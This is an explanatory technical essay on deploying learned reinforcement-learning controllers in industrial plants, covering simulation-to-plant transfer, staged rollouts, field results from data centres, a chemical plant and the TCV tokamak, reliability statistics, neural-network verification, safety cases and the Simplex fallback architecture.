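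The networks learn from the same data and can make the same mistake, so they can agree closely and still be wrong. The controller also needed new data, so in about 5% of its decisions it reversed the sign of the penalty to favour promising but uncertain actions among those that had passed the limit check. It made a decision every five minutes, so it ran about 14 small experiments a day on working equipment.

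Degrave and colleagues used a blunter method for conditions they knew their simulator represented badly. They ended the run with a large penalty when the simulated plasma entered one of these conditions, so the controller learned to avoid them. This works only where engineers already know the simulator is inaccurate.

The remaining countermeasure is to adjust the controller with plant data. In *Architecture of optimized digital twins for AI-based training*, Braun, Hajnorouzi and colleagues (2024) recommend training on many varied twins, then alternating between operating the real system and fine-tuning, so that engineers can test each change before release. They warn that a twin's errors can profoundly affect the trained component and may appear only in operation.

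Plant data have their own weakness, because a plant under steady control runs at few settings. Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator and began with less than a year of records from a rule-based controller that rarely varied many of its settings. Their network learned to predict energy use from other measurements rather than from the settings, so it was useless for choosing between actions even though its average error was small. The team found the fault by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what engineers expected. For example, a second chiller should waste energy when demand for cooling is low and save energy when it is high. The team eventually dropped the old records and trained only on data from the learned controller's own operation, although they had only about a tenth as much of it.

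### From simulation to control of the plant

Before each stage, engineers should write down which results would let the controller advance and which would stop it. Otherwise, a team that has already seen savings may be tempted to explain away a warning.

The first stage is software simulation, where thousands of runs can include faults too dangerous to cause on purpose, such as the vessel's thermometer slipping out of the liquid. A separately built model is a better test than the twin that trained the controller, because engineers can't use that twin to discover which of its errors the controller has learned to exploit. The vessel's controller might advance if it keeps the liquid below 90 °C in every run, including those with faults, and engineers can explain how it earns its score. The Japanese chemical company ENEOS Materials applied a similar rule to a controller for a distillation column.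 According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, the team went back to training whenever the controller's behaviour was hard to explain or its energy benefit was unclear.

Engineers can next connect the real control hardware to the simulated plant, which is called hardware-in-the-loop testing. The vessel's PLC runs its normal program, but its inputs and outputs are connected to the twin. This exposes faults in timing, units and communication. The PLC might store 80.0 °C as 800, or repeat the last command indefinitely when the network fails. The test can also show whether the controller gives the same answers on the plant's processor as on the training computers, which were different machines at TCV. It can't reveal anything about the vessel that the twin leaves out. Before the controller moves to the next stage, the system should deliver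 every command on time for several days and switch to a safe heater setting when someone unplugs the link. An unexplained late command should stop the rollout.

In shadow mode the controller receives live plant data, and engineers record its commands without carrying them out. They can observe, at almost no risk, how it responds to noisy sensors, missing readings and conditions absent from the twin, but not how its commands would affect the plant. If the existing controller sets 40% power and the learned one would have set 60%, the next temperature reflects the 40%. The log can't show where a series of 60% commands would have led, and simulating that series means relying on the twin again. Some disagreement with the existing controller is necessary, since a controller that always agreed would bring no benefit. But engineers should be able to explain every large disagreement before letting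 the learned controller run the plant, and they should not let it if any of its commands exceeded the plant's limits.

Yokogawa (2022), the Japanese automation company that supplied the controller for the ENEOS project, reports that the team compared it with past operating data, including periods when problems had occurred. The team then ran it on live data and asked whether experienced operators were satisfied with its instructions.

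The next stage is advice, in which operators see each command and decide whether to carry it out. The ENEOS operators did this for six months, entering the accepted valve settings by hand. The controller's choices now affect the plant for the first time, but the effects of rejected commands remain unknown. The rejections and the reasons for them are the most useful evidence. A falling rejection rate may mean that the controller has improved or that operators have stopped checking. The controller should advance when operators no longer find dangerous advice to reject and still catch bad suggestions inserted as a test.

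Advice suits slow processes such as the ENEOS column, where operators had been adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes. It is impractical for the heated vessel and impossible for TCV, which needs 10,000 commands a second. Such fast controllers have to go straight from simulation and shadow mode to real control, so they depend more on automatic limits.

In the last stage, the controller acts on the plant within narrow limits, which engineers gradually widen. The vessel's PLC might at first accept only powers between 40% and 60%, only while the liquid is between 78 and 82 °C, and only during the day shift. Engineers can now see how the controller responds to the results of its own actions. They still learn little about rare events or conditions outside the limits, so each widening is a new test. A controller that is constantly held back by a limit needs particular care, because it will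 behave differently as soon as the limit moves. A sensible rule is to widen the limits only after the controller has run with different batches, operators and seasons, and to stop if the trip activates or control returns to the old controller for an unexplained reason.

### Results from the field

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the best-known early case, in which a Google system that had advised data-centre operators since 2016 began to control the cooling directly. DeepMind and Google then worked with Trane on the two building trials. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) covers a controller trained in a simulator, and Yokogawa (2023) reports on a year of operation at ENEOS. The table compares these cases with TCV.

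| Case | Baseline | Duration | Reported result | Limits on the controller | Transfer of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google data centres | Performance before AI control | Nine months | Cooling efficiency gain rose from 12% to about 30% | Deliberately narrow operating range; local system checks each command | Operators can leave AI control at any time; automatic if it breaks a limit |
| University campus and mixed-use building | Trane's rule-based controller | Three months each | 9% and 13% less energy | 59 limits on commands, 24 on measurements | Automatic after an excessive breach or if no valid command exists; manual at any time |
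| ENEOS distillation column | Operators setting valves by hand | 35 days, then about a year | 40% less steam | Two valves; rule-based limits; existing interlocks | Operators stop the AI and return to conventional control |
| Meta pilot region | Airflow set by the previous rules | Since 2021 | 20% less fan energy, 4% less water | One setting, the supply airflow | Not described |
| TCV | Accuracy goal of 2 cm for plasma shape | About a second per discharge | Average shape error of 0.75 cm in the basic test | Operating limits learned in training | Conventional controller starts the plasma and hands over at a set time |

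The percentages aren't comparable because they measure different quantities against different baselines. Google's figure compares later performance with earlier performance, so changes in weather, equipment or operating practice may account for part of it. The Trane trials were much better designed. The learned controller and the existing one ran on alternate days, and the analysis left out the first two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. Trane had also tuned its own controller beforehand, so a poorly tuned baseline doesn't account for all the savings.

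Those savings were smaller in hot weather and at high demand, when the equipment was running near its maximum and the controller had fewer choices. Both trials took place between the warm and cool seasons, so they provide less evidence about the hottest days, when there is the least spare cooling to make up for a mistake. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the evidence as two live experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout.

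The same survey does not count Google's data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning, since it may be a form of predictive control, but Luo and colleagues call it reinforcement learning and say that their own algorithm is similar. The classification hardly matters for a safety assessment, because in either case a learned prediction determines which command goes to the equipment. It matters more that neither system is described as having trained in a twin. Both learned from plant data, so their success is little evidence of how well a controller transfers from simulation.

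One of the building controller's energy savings relied on a sensor error that maintenance could have removed. A chiller's own sensor read 2 °F higher than the sensor on the shared water pipe, where the limit was 45 °F. The controller learned to request 47 °F from the chiller, which produced water at 45 °F and used less energy. If a technician had then corrected the chiller's sensor, the same request would have produced water at 47 °F, above the limit, until the controller adapted. This would be a small problem in a building, but in a chemical plant, a command that became wrong after routine maintenance could be dangerous.

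### Simulator-trained cooling at Meta

Meta (2022) says it built a simulator because a miscalculation in a live data centre could cause problems such as a loss of power. The simulator calculates temperatures and energy use from the building's geometry, materials and cooling equipment. To train the controller, Meta starts from recorded conditions, tries different airflows in the simulator, and uses the best choices as examples. Engineers can also simulate weather and server loads that the building has never had.

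In the pilot, the controller set the supply airflow directly, and Meta reports that temperatures never left the permitted range. A fan's power rises roughly with the cube of its airflow, so the controller could cut fan energy by 20% with only about 7% less air, staying close to familiar conditions.

Meta's *Closed Loop Cooling Explained* (2026) states that the company has since extended the method to its air-cooled data centres. It repeats the pilot's savings but gives no figures for the larger rollout. The rollout is still evidence against the general claim in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization* (2025) that policies trained in simulators are "hardly deployable" in real data centres. That paper proposes learning from historical data instead. Its claim might be closer to the truth for operators of older sites, since Meta designed its own buildings and had detailed information about them.

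Equinix's *The Sustainability Stack* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that makes small airflow changes within set limits at several data centres, with a wider rollout under evaluation. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) mentions a 15,000-square-metre commercial building in Northern Europe where agents trained in a digital twin took control of heating and ventilation in 2020.

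### Four years at a chemical plant

The ENEOS column has the longest documented record of direct control. It separates butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. Operators had to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible, and conventional automation had not achieved both. The project began in August 2020, when the plant belonged to JSR. Yokogawa built a simulator of the plant and trained a controller in it, using an algorithm it had developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology.

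From 17 January to 21 February 2022, the controller ran the two valves for 840 hours. Control Global reports that nobody took over manually and that all product stayed within specification. The trial resumed after a maintenance shutdown, and ENEOS formally adopted the controller in March 2023. When an ENEOS manager described the project at Yokogawa's 2026 user conference, the controller had been in use for more than four years, through further shutdowns, without model-related problems.

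That is strong evidence that a controller trained in simulation can do useful work for years. The 40% saving needs more careful interpretation, because it refers only to the steam previously used to keep the liquid level steady under manual control, not to the whole plant's steam, and because the comparison had no alternating days like those in the Trane trials.

The accounts also differ on how well the controller handled change. Yokogawa announced in 2023 that the same model could stay in use after the plant was modified during a shutdown. But Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* says that a new, more stable version started work in April 2022 after maintenance. The two statements may refer to different shutdowns. Without dates and version numbers, an outsider can't tell how much of the record comes from one unchanged controller.

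In the same article, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators phoned several times during the 35-day trial to ask whether they could stop the AI. They were nervous because it moved the valves in ways they had not considered. The plant had a way to return to normal control, but some operators evidently weren't sure they were allowed to use it. Such a call may be harmless when valves move every 15 minutes, but operators of the heated vessel would have no time to make one. Before the trial starts, they therefore need permission to intervene.

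### A loss of control at TCV

The TCV work is the hardest test of transfer from simulation. The controller read 92 measurements and set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils, with no further training on the machine. But each run was short, and success for one second doesn't show that the controller would remain stable for a day.

In one of the later discharges, Tracey and colleagues used a controller to bring two features of the magnetic field close together. It nearly reached the target, but the plasma's vertical oscillations grew and control failed 0.58 seconds after the handover. Until then, the controller had followed the target more accurately than its predecessor, so its average accuracy did not indicate that it was about to fail.

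*Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a later trial of reinforcement learning on a second tokamak, the American DIII-D. At TCV, a newer design gives the learned component less authority. In *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (2026), Wang, Mele and colleagues use a network only to calculate target currents for the coils. Conventional controllers then set the voltages and keep the plasma stable. The network learned to imitate an existing physics calculation instead of learning by trial and error. They kept the network separate from the conventional controllers partly to allow for machine protection, and they list transfer from simulation among the concerns about reinforcement learning.

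### Savings are easier to show than safety

A trial can measure a 10% energy saving in a few months because every hour of operation adds evidence. The same hours provide little evidence about dangerous events, because those are rare. A controller that caused one dangerous event a year on average would have a 91% chance of completing a 35-day trial without one. A controller that caused one every ten years on average would have a 67% chance of running for four years without one. The ENEOS record makes frequent failures unlikely, but it can't establish the very low failure rates expected of a safety function.

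The choice of equipment also restricts what these cases can show. ENEOS looked for a process with useful data and a clear control objective. A cooling system can usually tolerate a small error, and Luo and colleagues allowed occasional minor breaches of the limits on measurements, but a limit that protects people from an explosion must not be breached even slightly.

The industrial operators also kept other controls and protections around the learned controller. That was the right decision, but it means a good safety record reflects the whole system, not the learned controller alone. Suppose the vessel's learned controller overheats the liquid once a month and the independent trip cuts the power every time. The plant has no accidents in a year, but the trip has acted twelve times. If the trip failed once in every hundred demands, the controller would cause damage about once every eight years.

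Almost all of the industrial evidence comes from companies that own, sell or use the systems, and Yokogawa also sponsored the *Control Global* article. These companies know their plants best, and the Trane trials show that developers can test their own work carefully, but the companies decide which results to publish. A research team at a fusion laboratory reported the only clear loss of control among these cases.

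The public record therefore contains too little data to estimate an accident rate for learned control of industrial equipment. Estimating one would require a count of accidents, the hours spent under learned control, and plant logs that show which controller was active when each accident happened. Near misses would be more informative because they are more common than accidents. The industrial accounts describe trips, interlocks and ways to hand back control, but none reports how often a protective trip occurred.

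## How much can testing, proof and a safety case establish?

For a safety function that works continuously, IEC 61508 sets an upper limit on the average rate of dangerous failures (those that could let harm happen) at each safety integrity level (SIL). The last two columns of the table show how long a test would have to run without a dangerous failure to support each limit with 95% confidence.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Test time with no failures | On one plant |
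|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 hours | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 million hours | 342 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 30 million hours | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 300 million hours | 34,000 years |

An operator who wanted to run the heated vessel's learned controller without a trip would have to show a failure rate in one of these bands.

### How long a test would have to run

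Suppose dangerous failures occur at random, at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in t hours is then e^(−λt). A test supports the claim that the rate is below λ if a system with exactly that rate would be unlikely to pass. If α is the largest acceptable chance of such a pass, then e^(−λt) = α, which gives

t = ln(1/α) / λ

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and ln(1/α) is about 3. Showing that the rate of dangerous failures is below one per 100,000 hours therefore takes about 300,000 hours, and showing that it is below one per million hours takes about 3 million.

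A single failure during the test raises the required 300,000 hours to about 474,000, even if engineers leave the controller unchanged. Normally they would correct the controller, and the earlier hours would then be evidence about a different one. Retraining has the same effect, so if engineers retrain a controller every month, each version accumulates at most about 730 hours.

Testing can be shared among identical plants. A hundred vessels would complete 300,000 hours in about four months, provided they all ran the same version of the controller in the conditions it will meet later. Even this is far too slow for the strictest targets. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, give the example of airliners, whose critical systems are allowed about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. A thousand copies tested at the same time would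 take more than a century to accumulate that many hours.

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) observed that no one can demonstrate that the most critical software meets its requirements in many cases. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA reached a similar conclusion the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at SIL 4, while another states that such tests can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

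Even a long enough test is valid evidence only under strict conditions. Bloomfield and Rushby require engineers to draw test cases at random from the operational profile, which is the mix of conditions the system will meet in use. The test equipment must reproduce the real environment, and the check that decides whether each test passed must be correct. Nothing may build up over time that would make later hours different from earlier ones. For the vessel, 300,000 hours of testing with one liquid and a clean heating element would satisfy the formula but leave out the batches and mineral scale most likely to cause problems.

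### When simulated hours count

A thousand copies of the vessel's twin, each running a hundred times faster than real time, would complete 300,000 simulated hours in three hours. Engineers can use those hours as evidence of a failure rate only if the controller fails in the twin at least as often as it would on the vessel. Faults and unusual batches must therefore occur in the simulation as often as they do at the plant, and the twin must respond to them correctly.

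The rate on the plant is at most

λ(plant) ≤ λ(twin) + δ

where δ is the rate of dangerous failures that would happen on the plant but not in the twin. More simulation narrows the uncertainty about λ(twin) and does nothing to δ. Suppose a self-heating liquid arrives once in ten years, the twin has no such liquid, and the controller overheats it. The plant's failure rate is then already above the SIL 1 limit, and a billion clean hours in the twin wouldn't reveal it. To show by observation that δ is below one in a million hours, engineers would need 3 million hours on real vessels, which is the test they were trying to avoid.

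Simulation gives better evidence about a narrower question, such as how the controller copes with a known fault. Plant records might show that the thermometer slips out of place once in five years. If a controller trained to recognise the sudden drop handles 3,000 simulated slips without overheating the liquid, the same formula gives 95% confidence that it would mishandle fewer than one slip in a thousand, or less than one dangerous failure in 5,000 years from this cause. The result depends on the twin simulating slips correctly, which engineers can check on the vessel with a harmless liquid, and it doesn't cover causes that nobody has listed.

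A simulated failure is useful under much weaker assumptions. If the controller overheats the vessel in the twin, engineers have a specific case to investigate, whether the fault is in the controller or the twin.

### Proving what a network will do

A test samples a controller's behaviour at particular points. Formal verification covers every input in a stated range, including values nobody has tried.

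A neural network passes its inputs through layers of neurons. In a common design, each neuron adds its inputs together using fixed weights, then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero if it isn't. A toy controller for the vessel might have two neurons and a single input x, the number of degrees above 80 °C:

h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, x − 4)

power = 60 − 10h₁ + 4h₂

The power is a percentage, and a result of zero or less switches the heater off. Engineers want to prove that the heater is off at every temperature from 88 to 90 °C, where x runs from 8 to 10. Over this range h₁ lies between 8 and 10, and h₂ between 4 and 6. The power therefore can't exceed 60 − 80 + 24 = 4%, but this limit is above zero, so it doesn't prove that the heater is off.

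The bound is too loose because it combines the smallest h₁ with the largest h₂, which never occur at the same temperature. If engineers split the range at 89 °C and repeat the calculation for each part, the upper bounds are 0% and −6%. The heater is therefore off throughout the range, which completes the proof.

The leading tools work in much the same way. They track how each neuron depends on the inputs, which gives tighter bounds, and split the problem wherever the bounds are still too loose. A tool ends with a proof, a counterexample to the requirement, or no answer because time has run out.

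*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 tools performed on networks with as few as about a hundred parameters and as many as 138 million. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 problems in the main track, producing 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers "vibe-coded" by having AI write the program, came second with 3,108.

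How often a verification tool can settle a problem depends heavily on the network. On six image classifiers, the tool α,β-CROWN settled 95% of 60,000 problems within a limit of 1,000 seconds each, but for one of the six it ran out of time on 14%. The settled problems include ones the network failed. The share of images for which the tool proved that small changes would never cause a wrong answer ranged from 28% to 66%.

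Verification tools also have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a counterexample they had reported finding. The worst, an early prototype, did so 955 times, and α,β-CROWN did so once. The organisers want each tool eventually to produce a proof that a separate program can check. Many tools also prove results for exact arithmetic, but the computer running the network rounds numbers, so a proof with only a tiny margin may not hold on the actual machine.

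The National Academies conclude that formal methods do not scale to large, deep networks, so verification has to rely on testing. This fits the vision systems they discuss, but control networks can be far smaller. The competition's networks for advising aircraft on collision avoidance each have 300 neurons and five inputs, and a heater controller might need fewer.

### From the network to the plant

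Engineers need a model of the plant as well as the network to establish how hot the liquid will get, because knowing that the heater is off at 88 °C isn't enough. They combine the two and calculate which states the combined system can reach. The tool starts with a set of possible states, bounds the network's commands over that set, and uses the plant model to bound the states one step later. It then repeats the process.

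For the toy controller, the same bounding method shows that the controller also commands zero power from 90 to 94 °C. Suppose the liquid starts below 88 °C and, as the worst case, the heater runs at full power until a zero-power command takes effect. If the liquid is just below 88 °C at one decision, it will be just below 90 °C at the next, ten seconds later. The controller then commands zero power, but the command takes 20 seconds to work, and the liquid gains another 4 °C. The liquid stays below 94 °C, so the trip at 95 °C does not activate. The same reasoning applies to every later decision, so the guarantee has no time limit.

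If mineral scale doubles the delay to 40 seconds, however, the liquid can get close to 98 °C, so the trip acts. The proof was correct, but it assumed a 20-second delay and an accurate thermometer.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a verdict that changes with the model. Three tools proved that a neural network would bring a pendulum into the required range of angles and keep it there for half a second. In their models, the network issued a command every 0.05 seconds and held it until the next. A fourth tool, immrax, can model only a controller that responds continuously, and under that assumption the same network failed with the same pendulum.

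The report covers 12 benchmark systems, and several have more than one case to check. The table shows how many cases each team reported for the three tools that used the intended timing.

| Tool | Cases reported | Proved safe or successful | Shown to fail | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 23 | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | 22 | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | 17 | 11 | 4 | 2 |

These rates somewhat overstate what the tools can do, because the teams could leave out cases their tools didn't handle. One of CORA's proofs also covers a smaller set of starting states than the benchmark specifies. No controller had more than a thousand neurons, and most of the proofs cover only a few seconds of operation. A controller for docking a spacecraft looked stable in simulation, but no tool could prove that it kept to its speed limit for 40 seconds.

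Developers can make verification easier by how they train a network. In the report, two networks steer the same simulated robot around an obstacle. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the network with standard training and about two seconds to verify the one trained to allow for uncertainty in the robot's state.

A proof can also cover a plant whose behavior is uncertain if the model includes a range of values, such as any delay from 10 to 40 seconds. The toy controller would fail, which is useful to know before installation. If a better controller passed, engineers would have to check whether the delay stays below 40 seconds and the model's other assumptions hold, instead of whether some untested combination of conditions could overheat the vessel. This is easier because they can measure the delay every time the vessel heats up.

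### The safety case

Test results, proofs and plant records each support part of a conclusion about safety. A safety case brings them together as evidence for a claim about the system in a stated setting, with an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. Its writers break a broad claim into narrower ones until each is specific enough to test or measure, as in the argument for the UK airspace twin. Regulators in nuclear power, medical devices and air traffic control already use safety cases.

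*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes AMLAS, a method from the University of York for building a safety case for a learned component. The method has six stages that run alongside development. Each stage produces documents that fill in part of a template argument, and a failure at one stage can send the team back to an earlier one. The York team's worked example is a car's camera system that recognises stop signs. The right-hand column of the table outlines how the method might be applied to the heated vessel.

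| Stage | Stop-sign detector | Vessel controller |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Detect a sign in 95% of video frames within 80 metres | Cause the trip to act at most once in ten years |
| 2. Requirements for the learned part | Average precision of at least 0.90, including in rain, fog and glare | Heater off from 88 °C upwards; trip stays idle with delays of 10 to 40 seconds and thermometer errors up to 1 °C |
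| 3. Data | Remove German signs not used in Britain; add artificial images of heavy rain | Show that simulated batches match real ones; keep some real batches away from the developers |
| 4. Training | Record the reasons for choosing each model and training method | Record the reward, the range of simulated delays and the rejected controllers |
| 5. Verification | Add difficult images; find how much fog makes the detector fail | Prove the limits on heater power; test thermometer faults and self-heating liquids |
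| 6. Deployment | Repeat the tests after compressing the network for the car's computer | Repeat the tests on the plant's hardware; keep measuring the delay |

The first stage matters most because it determines how much the rest of the case has to show. Suppose the vessel's owner will tolerate damage once in 1,000 years, and the trip fails at most once in a hundred demands. The controller can then cause a demand at most once in ten years, provided nothing makes the controller and the trip fail together. By the formula for test time, showing that the controller meets this limit would take 30 years of operation without a demand on one vessel, or three years on ten vessels. Without the trip, the controller would have to meet the 1,000-year target alone, which would take 3,000 years to test on one vessel.

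The third stage of AMLAS requires data that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. The team divides them into development, internal test and verification data, and people independent of the developers manage the verification data. A controller trained in a twin gets most of its data from simulation, so the evidence that the twin matches the plant becomes part of the controller's safety case.

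AMLAS was not designed for a controller like this one. Paterson and colleagues say that it mainly covers networks that learn from labelled examples to recognise or predict things, and that reinforcement learning needs further work. One group has still applied it to a reinforcement-learning system that recommends drug and fluid doses for sepsis. Such applications show that teams can carry out the process, but they are much weaker evidence that it prevents accidents.

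A safety case also has to allow for the possibility that its claims are wrong. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) argues that dependability claims are rarely certain and that expert judgement will remain important. Even a small doubt can greatly raise the probability of failure that has to be assumed. Suppose experts are 99% sure that the vessel's trip fails no more than once in 1,000 demands, but can't rule out that it never works if they are wrong. The probability of failure could then be as high as 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 1.1%. To support the original claim of one in 1,000, they would have to reduce their doubt, because a stricter target for the trip would hardly help while the 1% doubt remained.

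### The component or the system around it?

Bloomfield and Rushby think strong assurance should rest mainly on the system around a learned component. They point out that nobody can test aircraft software for a billion hours, but it still meets its targets because engineers also examine its design and understand why it works. That understanding gives engineers grounds for confidence before testing begins.

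Confidence in a system before testing greatly affects the reliability that engineers can claim after it. If a system has run for n hours without failure and engineers know nothing else about it, the chance of another m hours without failure is roughly n/(n + m). After 10,000 hours without failure, the chance of a further 100,000 is only about 9%. If engineers can instead justify 95% confidence, before any testing, that the system has no dangerous faults, the chance after the same 10,000 hours is at least 96%. This holds however often the system would fail if it did have such faults. The test adds little more than one percentage point to the initial 95%.

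Bloomfield and Rushby argue that nobody can justify such initial confidence in a learned component. Developers arrive at its behaviour by experimenting on a limited set of examples, and its inner workings are too opaque to explain why it should behave safely outside those examples. They therefore recommend surrounding it with simpler, conventionally engineered systems that can detect and stop dangerous behaviour, so that the safety case needs only weak assumptions about the learned part. In their example, an AI flies an unmanned aircraft, and ordinary navigation equipment takes over if the aircraft leaves its permitted airspace.

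Relying on a protective system works well when that system can recognise danger without machine learning. The vessel's trip needs only a thermometer. Protection is harder for a factory vehicle that shares the floor with people, because a system that recognises people may itself need machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the learned component also needs assurance in such cases, and describe a spectrum between the two approaches. They also warn that protective systems add complexity and can create new hazards.

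*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023), from the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich, addresses the harder task of arguing that the learned component itself is safe. It proposes examining separately how far people can trust the stated context, the evidence, and the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claims. For the vessel, a reviewer would ask whether the list of liquids is complete, whether the test batches were independent of the training data, and whether switching the heater off at 88 °C is enough to keep the trip from activating. Running more simulated hours could not settle any of these questions. The paper describes an earlier project that produced a convincing case for a simple learned function, because its developers could establish the relevant facts about the function and its surroundings with high certainty. But it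 also reports that the industry has not agreed on which methods are sufficient for safety-critical uses.

The case for assuring the component is therefore strongest when the component is small. It is reasonable to call a network opaque when it has millions of weights and reads camera images, but much less so when it is a controller with a few inputs, whose output engineers can bound at every temperature. Engineers still can't prove that the plant will behave as the model does, and a trip protects against a mismatch between the two as well as against a bad controller.

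In practice the two sides disagree less than their labels suggest. Paterson and colleagues also treat safety as a property of the whole system and call for backup and recovery mechanisms around the learned component. The two sides still disagree about how much a safety case may rely on that component behaving well. In the vessel example, a cautious owner could avoid relying on the controller at all when deciding whether the trip is good enough, but still insist on verifying the controller so that the trip rarely has to act.

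### Arguing for a conclusion already reached

A safety case starts from the claim that a system is safe, and the people who write it usually want the system to be used. As Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has long argued, both encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for supporting evidence and explain away the rest. The Nimrod Review (2009), an official British inquiry, found a severe example after a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The team preparing the aircraft's safety case had already assumed it was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed serious fire hazards.

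Engineers would be tempted to reason the same way at a plant whose learned controller has saved energy for a year. They might dismiss a simulated overheating as a fault in the twin, yet accept without question thousands of runs from the same twin that showed no problem.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a report for the British defence laboratory Dstl, list personal bias among the reasons for doubting a safety case. They recommend writing down "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim might be false or inadequately supported, and answering each one in the safety case. A record of the real vessel reaching 96 °C would be direct evidence against the claim that the controller keeps it below 94 °C. If the developers turned out to have seen the verification batches, the claim could still be true, but there would be much less reason to believe it.

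They also suggest a counter-case, which argues for the opposite conclusion. For the vessel, a critic from outside the project could try to show that the controller will overheat the liquid within a year. This helps only if the critic has enough time, access to the data and no stake in the launch. The owner could also let the critic choose some of the final tests after the developers have frozen the controller, so that the tests aren't limited to conditions the developers expect it to handle.

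## What takes over when the learned component cannot be trusted?

The heated vessel's independent trip should prevent damage even if the learned controller sends a bad command. But every trip interrupts production, and nothing else protects the vessel if the trip fails. Engineers therefore add a layer that acts earlier, while the liquid is still below 95 °C. This layer takes control away from the learned component or corrects its commands. Its design depends on whether the equipment is safe when it stops.

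### Equipment that can stop and equipment that can't

The vessel is safe with its heater off, though the owner may lose a batch. Most conveyors are also safe when stopped, as is a factory vehicle that can brake in time. For such equipment, the fallback can be a simple stop command, and the main question is how early it must be sent.

If a process can't stop, the fallback has to control it, so the fallback needs working sensors, power and actuators, and engineers have to test it as a controller. Aircraft in flight and the cooling fans in a server hall, for example, have to keep running. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a system that keeps aircraft from flying into the ground, using a fixed manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull-up, as its fallback. In the two building trials with Trane, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, the learned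 controller only recommended targets for the existing controllers to follow, so those controllers were already running whenever it handed control back.

Many plants can stop safely, but stopping is expensive. They can use a fallback controller for small problems and shut down for serious ones. From here on, the vessel's fallback is an ordinary temperature controller that heats gently below 80 °C and switches the heater off above it. The trip stays in place in case the fallback also fails.

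### The Simplex architecture

Engineers originally devised the Simplex architecture to try out new controllers on running equipment. It combines a learned controller, a fallback controller, a runtime monitor and a switching rule. At the vessel, each ten-second cycle would go as follows:

1. The learned controller reads the sensors and proposes a heater power.
2. The fallback controller calculates its own command from the same readings.
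3. The runtime monitor checks whether the fallback could still keep the liquid below 95 °C if the learned controller stayed in charge for one more cycle.
4. If it could, the PLC carries out the learned command. Otherwise it carries out the fallback's command, and the fallback stays in control until the conditions for returning control are met.

The third step depends on what *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls recoverable states, those from which the fallback can keep the equipment within its limits from then on. Liquid at 94 °C with the heater at full power is within the 95 °C limit, but its state isn't recoverable because heat already on its way will carry it past the limit. A common switching rule therefore subtracts a margin from the limit, based on how fast the equipment's state can change and how long a correction takes.

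At the vessel, the 10 seconds until the monitor's next decision and the heater's 20-second delay leave time for 6 °C of warming at full power, so the switching temperature is

T(switch) = 95 − 0.2 × (10 + 20) − e

where e is the largest error expected from the thermometer. With a perfect thermometer the switch must come by 89 °C. If the thermometer may read 2 °C too low, the switch must come by 87 °C.

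This formula doesn't include the neural network, so engineers can retrain or replace the learned controller without redoing the calculation, provided the heater and the delay stay the same. If mineral scale increased the delay from 20 seconds to 40, the switch would have to happen by the time the temperature reached 83 °C, only 3 °C above normal.

The rule is conservative because it assumes full power throughout. That doesn't matter at 80 °C, but the learned controller could never run for a product that had to be kept at 88 °C. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026) notes more generally that checks looking one control period ahead need very little computing, but become conservative when they can certify only a small set of states.

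Simplex also relies on the monitor and the fallback running in every cycle. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If an operating system crash stops the monitor, that protection is lost. At the vessel, engineers could avoid this by running the monitor and the fallback in the PLC and putting the neural network on a separate server.

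### Simplex on a pendulum and a rover

In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) tested the design on one machine that must stay under control and one that can stop. Each machine used a single circuit board, on which software separated the neural network from the monitor and the fallback.

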